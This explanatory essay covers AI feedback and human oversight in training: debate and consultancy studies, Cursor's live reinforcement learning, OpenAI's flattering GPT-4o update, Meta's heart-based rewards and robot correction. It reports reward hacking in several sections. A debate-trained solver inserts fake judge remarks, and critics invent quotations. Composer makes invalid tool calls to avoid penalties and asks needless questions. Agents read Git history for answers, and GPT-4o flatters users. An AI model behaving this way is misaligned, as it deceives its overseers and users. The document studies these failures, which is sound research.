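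Rubrics extend the approach to tasks that a program can't check. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and an AI judge decides whether an output meets each one. For the beach post, a rubric might give 5 points for mentioning the first date, 3 for mentioning the nerves and −4 for any invented detail. A summary that mentions both but invents the name of the festival gets 5 + 3 − 4 = 4. Lambert describes how researchers first used AI feedback to replace human preference labels, then to evaluate models, and then to provide rewards based on rubrics. People can write the criteria before training begins, as Anthropic's researchers did with their principles, but they no longer need to see the outputs.

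### What developers do now

Anthropic's documents show that it kept using written principles after the original experiment. In an undated summary, Anthropic calls RLHF with crowdworkers the industry standard and describes Constitutional AI as easier to scale and more transparent. In January 2026 the company published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses in training. This version replaces the list of separate principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Applying explanations takes more interpretation than applying a short rule, so the result depends more on the judge.

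Developers still buy human labels too, as the data vendors' weekly deliveries show, though the amounts are mostly private.

### Whether AI feedback is the better instrument

AI labels are probably good enough for many tasks. They don't have to be perfect to improve on human labels, which are a weaker standard than they seem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that labellers often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. Removing the most inconsistent labellers from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of rubric rewards, concludes that training is robust to mistakes by the judge.

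How far that conclusion extends depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. The study tested whether a judge's agreement with a more trusted judge predicts how good the policy becomes, but it didn't separate harmful errors from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues, whose results did much to make AI feedback respectable, warned that such feedback could pass on and amplify the judge's biases. They wanted trained human experts to remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

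Replacing labellers with a model also means that fewer people read the outputs during training. Bai and colleagues warned that their method makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. Labellers notice things they were not asked about. The labellers in OpenAI's 2019 experiment saw the explicit text that the reversed-sign bug produced, whereas an AI judge would have kept scoring it as instructed. A team that trains with AI feedback can restore some of this protection cheaply by paying a few people to read a sample of outputs every day and allowing them to stop the run.

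## Replacing the human judge in oversight research: the case of debate

Debate is an oversight method in which AI systems argue so that a person who knows less than they do can work out who is right. In several early studies, people did both the arguing and the judging. By 2024 some researchers used language models for both roles, and in August 2026 Google DeepMind published a study that trained a model to debate, with another model as the only judge. Replacing the human judge is riskier than using AI feedback to train an assistant, because one of the main questions debate research needs to answer is how well people judge.

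### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so both should learn to avoid claims an opponent can refute. This works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the original version, the judge checks only one small part of the dispute, so a person with little time could in theory settle a very complicated question.

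*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example based on a story in which an alien ship carries off a group of humans. The question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. One debater argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The other replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who hasn't read the story has to weigh these arguments and a few quotations.

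To test whether the second debater helps, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose. The judge questions a single adviser, who defends the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. This imitates the worst case of RLHF, a model that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser misleads the judge half the time. A stricter test is whether judges do better with a debate than with no help.

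### People in every role

In 2019, language models could not yet argue well enough to debate in ordinary language. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments with people as both debaters and judges, so that researchers could learn how well people judge debates without waiting for better models.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried a related idea on a small scale. It split short arguments about film reviews into steps and showed each participant one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some false claims, but they disagreed so often about individual steps that the method was unreliable even for short arguments.

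At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions with counterintuitive answers, many of them from the book *Thinking Physics*. According to Michael and colleagues, these debates revealed a problem that Barnes and Christiano named "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater can build a long argument with so many parts that neither side can say which step is wrong, although both know the conclusion is false. The judge may then be unable to tell this argument from a long, sound one.

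Larger experiments followed in 2022. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. For some questions they had only the story, for others they also had quotations the writers had picked, and for the rest they had the arguments too. They were most accurate when they had the quotations but not the arguments.

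In their second study, Parrish and colleagues had about ten writers add counter-arguments, so that the format was closer to a debate than one argument per side. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, which was not a significant difference. When the team gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the arguments again made no clear difference.

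The design may explain these failures. Judges could skim the story and may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments. Debaters also knew that nobody would answer their last statement, so they could mislead the judge in it without being caught.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) used a broader design called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts. Researchers measure how close the non-experts come to expert answers. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant about exam questions and about stories they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. The experiment used known correct answers in place of real experts. Because the assistant had no opponent, the experiment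 was closer to consultancy than to debate, except that nobody told the assistant which answer to defend.

Michael and colleagues got the first clearly positive result for debate. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges couldn't see the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The team also tried GPT-4 as the debater or adviser, with people still judging. They ran 413 sessions in all.

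| Who argued | Judges' accuracy in debate | Judges' accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Only the difference between the two human conditions was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.04). The team added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the study, so the four groups weren't fully comparable. GPT-4 in 2023 was also bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, whereas dishonest human consultants fooled them in 40% of sessions.

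Each judge received a score of

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gave 80% to the correct answer after two extra rounds scored −0.42, and one who said 50% at the start and stopped scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those, the average judge would have scored better by declaring the question a toss-up and going home.

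The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. For the next stage, the team planned to train an AI judge on human verdicts, train AI debaters against that judge, and keep correcting the judge with new human verdicts as the debaters improved. Although people had done all the judging in this project, the team expected a model to give most of the verdicts during training.

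### From both kinds of judge to models alone

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model judges directly. Language models did all the arguing. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. A program marked the quotations that matched the story, so judges knew which to trust.

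| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People were more accurate than the model in every condition, but debate raised accuracy by 28 points over answering without help for both kinds of judge. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for the model. With model judges, the team also found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants to less accurate ones.

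The human half of the study was slow. The team recruited 30 judges, kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best, and spent five weeks testing the set-up before a four-week main experiment. It collected 6,476 judgements in over a thousand hours, or about nine minutes each. At $18 an hour, each judgement comes to $2.80. A live run with 20,000 judgements would cost about $74,000 with Prolific's academic fee, compared with $8,000 for the same number of one-minute choices between summaries.

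People also remember what they have read, so a person who has seen one question about a story knows too much to judge another. A language model can judge the same question in every experiment. Khan and colleagues had only 200 usable questions for their human experiments. If each judge can answer 200, 20,000 judgements would take a hundred judges.

In their experiments, judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. This makes human studies easier, because people can judge debates whenever they have time, although a training run would still have to wait for their verdicts.

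Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". This let them cover nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions with pictures. They sampled 128 questions from each set and called the models about five million times. Most of these comparisons would have been unaffordable with human judges working at the pace of Khan's.

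Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. If the judge was also the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on questions without pictures.

In another version of the experiment, the adviser defended the answer it thought was right. When the adviser was wrong, the judges tended to accept its answer. They caught far more of these mistakes in debate, but they also rejected more correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suspected that language models judge debates poorly partly because they are trained mostly to answer questions directly. They suggested human studies for comparison, and said a key uncertainty was whether people could follow arguments from AI systems far more capable than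 themselves.

### Training a debater against a weaker model

In all these studies, the debaters were people or existing models prompted to argue. But debate is meant to be a training method, and a model trained to win debates may argue very differently. Other groups had already trained debaters, mostly on the same kind of reading questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a debater on competition-style mathematics problems. The correct answers were known, but the team used them only to measure progress.

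1. The policy, a model of about the standard of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a problem and writes out its solution.
2. The same policy, now with instructions to act as a critic, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes out of eight accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

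Training improves the policy in both roles but never changes the judge. The team compared this method with plain AI feedback, which leaves out the critic, and with training on checked answers, a kind of verifiable reward.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Plain AI feedback | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Checked answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between plain AI feedback and checked answers.

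After the peak, accuracy with plain AI feedback fell while the judge's approval kept rising. This matters more than the two extra points. The solver had learned to add remarks to its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks less than a third of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

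The team used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.63. If it later accepts 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, the solver's reward rises because the judge accepts 93 solutions instead of 75, but the coefficient drops to 0.25. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily under plain AI feedback and held up much longer in debate, where accuracy also stayed near its peak. This is valuable because on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

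The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. The team then tried penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably produce models that fool the judge. But a short limit makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle mistake.

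The critic's standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded, because conceding earned it less reward. When the team weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critic made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Giving the solver a chance to reply improved the judge's verdicts, but both sides resorted to bold type and capital letters.

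The experiment is good evidence that debate can delay reward hacking when a weaker model is the judge, but it is less informative about human judges. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, so the work it judged was not far beyond its ability, and mathematics has definite right answers. The policy also learned tricks that work on Flash Lite, and few people would be fooled by a solution that included a fake verdict attributed to them.

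### Two studies with people

In October 2026, two teams published studies of how people judge debates between models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people through Prolific. Each judged a claim about a little-known development in science or technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). The team ensured that about half the participants started with the wrong general belief about their topic. Participants answered a question, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or took part in a consultancy, and then answered again.

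Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate result comes from one of five groups, not all 507 people. The percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. The improvement is statistically significant, but it started from below chance. With 92 people, the standard error around 50% is about 5 points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. A confidence-weighted vote among several people who had read the debate did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

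The team also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models. The models answered normally in one set of tests. In another, their instructions gave them a general belief about the topic, which was right half the time.

| Judge | Before and after debate, answering normally | Before and after debate, with an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
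| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Smaller open models didn't improve significantly in any test. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it answered normally.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether rhetorical tricks can sway human judges. Two language models argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The team rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tricks: making an early claim stick in the judge's mind, faulty logic, professional jargon or extra length. Each of the 369 participants included in the final analysis judged one debate.

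The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 88 participants correctly identified the side that was using a trick, and they sided with it less often than the others did (48% versus 63%). Judges who notice manipulation may therefore discount it.

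The experiment probably overstates the danger in one respect. The team rewrote only the manipulating side's text, so the opponent never responded to the trick. In a real debate, the opponent could point out the jargon or bad logic, which is how debate is supposed to protect the judge. The team also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. Tricks chosen for their effect on people rather than models might work better.

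Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so the difference could be because two of the stories were easier.

The two studies also differed in their ethics review. The University of Buenos Aires's ethics committee approved Carro's study. Brown University's review board didn't formally class Liu's as human-subjects research, although the study analysed people's judgement.

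### Whether models can stand in for human judges

The data don't support the sharp contrast in Carro's title, which suggests that debate helps people and not models. Such a contrast would make model judges a poor guide to how debate works with people. When they weren't assigned a belief, the five larger models were right 85–93% of the time before the debate began, probably because they had learned the facts in training. The people started at 41%, so they had far more room to improve.

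When the models started near 50%, two of the five improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points, compared with 16 for people. This comparison is closer but still imperfect, because a person with a false belief can just correct it, whereas these models were told to answer from an assigned point of view and also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that kept its assigned belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

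Khan's experiment is a fairer comparison because neither the human nor the model judges could have read the story. Both gained 28 points. A model judge can therefore give a reasonable idea of whether debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks and can prove where it came from.

Models are less reliable substitutes for human judges in studying which kinds of argument win. Khan's model judges favoured longer arguments, sometimes accepted quotations that the program had failed to verify, and were overconfident, whereas people judging debates were underconfident. Claude 2.1 was also much more persuasive to the model judges than GPT-3.5, but human judges were about equally accurate with either model debating.

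Human judges also differ from one another. Khan's team selected its 21 judges for their work on earlier debates, and they had weeks of practice. Each participant in Carro's and Liu's studies judged one real debate. Accuracy after a debate was 88% in Khan's study, 58% in Carro's and about 50% in Liu's. The task, the evidence and the judges' experience all varied, so these figures don't provide a single human baseline for checking a model.

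Debate has helped human judges when the debaters could quote evidence that the judges couldn't see, and it probably helps some people correct false beliefs. It helps model judges in similar conditions, and in mathematics it can keep a policy from fooling a weaker judge if the critiques have a length limit. None of these studies had people judge while the debaters were learning from their verdicts. The debaters in Liu's experiment used tricks because the researchers told them to, and they weren't trained on what had worked. A policy in training would keep using whatever persuaded its judges, as the DeepMind solver did with its fake remarks.

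A team could learn part of what is missing without a live loop by training a debater against a model judge and saving copies early, midway and late in training. People would then judge 300 debates from each copy. At nine minutes per judgement, this would take 135 hours and cost about $3,200, including Prolific's fee. If people remained accurate while the model judge got worse, the debater's tricks would be specific to that judge. But the debater would never have received a human verdict in training, so the test could miss tricks it would have learned to use on people.

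## Where people do train models live: products and robots

Live training with people does happen outside oversight research. The company behind the code editor Cursor has released new versions of a coding model several times a day, each retrained on how programmers reacted to the previous version. In robotics, researchers take the controls from a robot whenever it is about to make a mistake, and the robot learns from the correction. Neither approach needs a crowd of paid labellers, because Cursor's users give feedback in the course of their own work and a robot needs only one operator.

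### How Cursor turns users' actions into rewards

Cursor began with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or carries on typing to reject it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

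0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by staying silent unless the chance is at least 25%.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each round of releasing a version and collecting reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

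Composer, Cursor's larger model, reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's behalf. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe its training cycle in 2026:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens of these interactions and convert them into rewards. The company hasn't published the full formula, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes.
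3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark of software tasks, to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could complete 33 cycles in the week that Anthropic took for one update in 2022. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, but each update still needs a large batch of interactions because users' reactions are a noisy signal.

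Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. If the fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is relative, a starting rate of 10% of messages would drop only to about 9.7%. Cursor doesn't report starting rates, user numbers or margins of error. Faster responses may also have made users happier even if the code was no better.

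Cursor uses real people because they are harder to simulate than the computers they use. A training program can reproduce files and commands almost exactly, but simulating a user introduces errors. Even so, Cursor does much of its training without users. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes two loops. In the slower outer loop, user feedback and A/B tests show which behaviours need work. The inner loop trains the model on generated tasks, such as restoring a feature deleted from a working program, and checks the results with automatic tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

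### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards during live training. The first was to make invalid tool calls (the commands it uses to open a file or run a program) on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, trying earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call removes the example from training and avoids that penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

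In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to spot because asking is often desirable, such as when a request is ambiguous. The reward never discouraged asking too many questions, so without a correction the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

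Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas users who need working code will object. The two exploits only partly support this argument. Users were probably annoyed by the broken calls and needless questions, but the reward didn't reflect their annoyance, and Cursor's staff had to fix the reward themselves. Staff can catch cheating in simulations too. Robinson describes agents that searched a project's Git history, the record of its earlier versions, for the solution to a task. Cursor now removes the history before such tests.

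The claim is most convincing for faults that users notice quickly, such as an edit that stops a program from running. A security flaw that nobody notices can stay in the code for months, and Cursor's software can't distinguish the edit that introduced it from one the user was happy with.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Users can also reward a model's fault because they enjoy it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday the 25th and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

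The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

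OpenAI again relied too heavily on user approval when it tested the finished model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic evaluations, which didn't measure flattery, looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

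This wasn't live training, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it is relevant to Cursor's argument. Wide use revealed the flattery within days, after the ratings and the A/B test had not. On a five-hour cycle, a model could go through nine more updates in the two days OpenAI spent watching the release. Programmers are probably better protected than people who ask a chatbot for personal advice, because they usually notice when their code doesn't work.

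### Hearts, complaints and considered judgements

Meta tested the effect of giving users' reactions more weight in training. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million replies, 100,000 of which had received one. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on expert annotators' judgements, and used the combination to train three versions of a Llama model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

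| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 per million replies | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. With the highest weight on hearts, it repeatedly produced goodbyes in reply to someone who was typing gibberish. Replies from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. The reward model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores because few people put a heart on a refusal.

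A heart shows that someone liked a reply, whereas the annotators had judged which reply was more useful. Han and colleagues found that the replies people liked were usually the more useful ones, but that this became less true with strong training on hearts. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace labellers with users in alignment research. A debate judge has to weigh both sides before choosing, but a product records the same click whether or not the user has checked the answer carefully.

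A user's next message is more informative than a click. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise. The team had a Llama model rewrite unsatisfactory replies using the feedback, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the team had first replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so the users' feedback was about replies that were no longer in the data.

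Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains. The method shows the same model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original reply. Token i gets the training signal

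Aᵢ = log[π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the reply up to that token. Suppose the model gave a 40% chance to the comma after "yes", and only 2% once it had seen the complaint. The signal is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3, so training makes the comma less likely. The "yes" itself keeps its probability or gains some.

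Training on 14,000 conversations raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller Qwen model's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but the model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. Results were less encouraging in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, where Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the content of users' feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

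All three studies of follow-up messages used stored conversations with other models. Kleine Buening's method can update a model after every message, but the team tested continual learning with simulated users.

### Correcting a robot by hand

Robotics has the clearest published examples of people training models live. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that learns tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard.

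1. The operator steers the robot by remote control for about five minutes to collect camera images of success and failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy, and supplies the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises by itself while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or is heading for trouble, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a device for steering in three dimensions, and then hands back control.
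4. Training runs alongside the practice and regularly sends the robot an updated policy. Half of each training batch comes from a store of human demonstrations and half from a store of practice. Corrections go into both stores, so they count for more than the moves the robot chose itself.

The table gives success rates over 100 attempts. The imitation method in the first three rows learned from as many attempts and corrections as HIL-SERL but copied the operator instead of using a reward. For object flipping, the imitation method learned only from demonstrations.

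| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL without corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | Not tested | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 100% |

A hundred successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The version without corrections had 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, so on the memory card and dashboard tasks, live corrections achieved something that extra offline data didn't. They made no difference on the flipping task. Luo's team considered live correction impractical for another task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and used 30 demonstrations instead.

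Training on all twelve tasks took about 24 hours, including pauses. At $18 an hour, an operator's wages would be about $430, although the robots and the preparation cost far more. The operator can be a member of the research team, so the team doesn't have to recruit anyone or wait for labels to come back.

This works largely because the tasks are short. The trained robots finished most of them in 2 to 14 seconds, so the operator soon sees whether a correction helped. A correction also contains more information than a choice between two outputs, because it shows the robot what to do. Giving good corrections takes some skill. Luo and colleagues warn that if the operator keeps stepping in for long stretches and finishing the task, the algorithm overestimates how well the robot is doing and training can become unstable. One trained person can learn to avoid this and will give more consistent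 corrections than a changing crowd.

In HIL-SERL, the reward comes from a classifier instead of the operator, so the robot can't earn more reward by looking successful to the operator. It could still learn to fool the classifier, and the team collected extra images to correct the classifier's mistakes. Oversight research lacks these advantages. Debates take minutes to judge, and a judge who doesn't know the answer can't take over and demonstrate it.

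Other groups have adopted the approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations per task and adds live corrections on five tasks, some involving soft objects. The team also ran the public code for HIL-SERL and two other methods on its own robot. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several successors, including some that use corrections to improve large models that turn images and written instructions into movements. It criticises them for learning each task as a single whole and not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see.

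### What outsiders can repeat

| | Cursor's Composer | GPT-4o update | Research on stored chats | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About five hours per version | About two months between major updates | None, since the feedback already exists | Seconds |
| Cost of feedback | No wages, but needs a popular product | No wages, but needs a popular product | Free to download | One operator for 1 to 6 hours per task |
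| Consent | A privacy setting | ChatGPT's terms and settings | Given when the chats were collected | The operator knows the purpose |
| Repeatability | Outsiders lack the users, the data and the full reward | Outsiders lack the users, the data and the full reward | Anyone can train on the same chats | Public code, but each operator corrects differently |
| Publication | Company blog posts | Company post-mortem | Research papers | Research paper |

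Companies with many users avoid most of the delay and the wage bill, and they can often do without the ethics review that a university would require. They get consent through a setting. Cursor, for example, may train on code, prompts and editing actions if a user turns Privacy Mode off, but not if it is on (Cursor, *Data Use & Privacy Overview*). Users choose when they create an account, though not always deliberately. Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to having allowed training by accident. SpaceX has since acquired Cursor (OpenAI, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026), so users who allowed training before then agreed to share their code with a company that now has a different owner.

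Nobody else can check Cursor's results without a comparable stream of users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an attempt in October 2025 to reproduce the training of Tab. The team modified an open-source coding assistant to report whether a user accepted each suggestion within ten seconds. But the team didn't have enough users, so they had a language model score the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. A small coding model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, higher than a model about twenty times its size. This shows that the software works, but it is weak evidence of how programmers would have reacted.

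University researchers can sometimes get access to a company's users. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a university team's entry in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition that let the public talk to the team's chatbot. The team collected about 800 usable ratings in ten days to compare two versions of it. At that rate, collecting the 20,000 judgements for one live run would take 250 days. The users also changed during the competition. The team thought later users probably expected more of the chatbot, which made it hard to compare the results with those of an earlier test.

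## Did these obstacles decide which methods were developed and published?

Unlike Cursor or a robotics laboratory, alignment researchers usually have to recruit and pay people for their judgements, and they seldom train live. It is tempting to conclude that the obstacles decided which oversight methods the field developed. The argument has three premises:

1. Research with live human judges is slower and more expensive than research without them.
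2. Researchers choose projects partly by how quickly they will get results.
3. As a result, methods that researchers can test without people get more work than their merit warrants.

There is strong evidence that live human-in-the-loop training costs more, and reasonable evidence that researchers prefer quick projects. Establishing that the field has neglected better methods is much harder, because researchers also had other reasons to replace people.

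### The price of a human result

A live run with 20,000 human judgements costs about $8,000 at the rates used earlier. The same number of judgements from a current AI model costs about $2 to $180, so a team could repeat the experiment dozens of times for the price of one human run.

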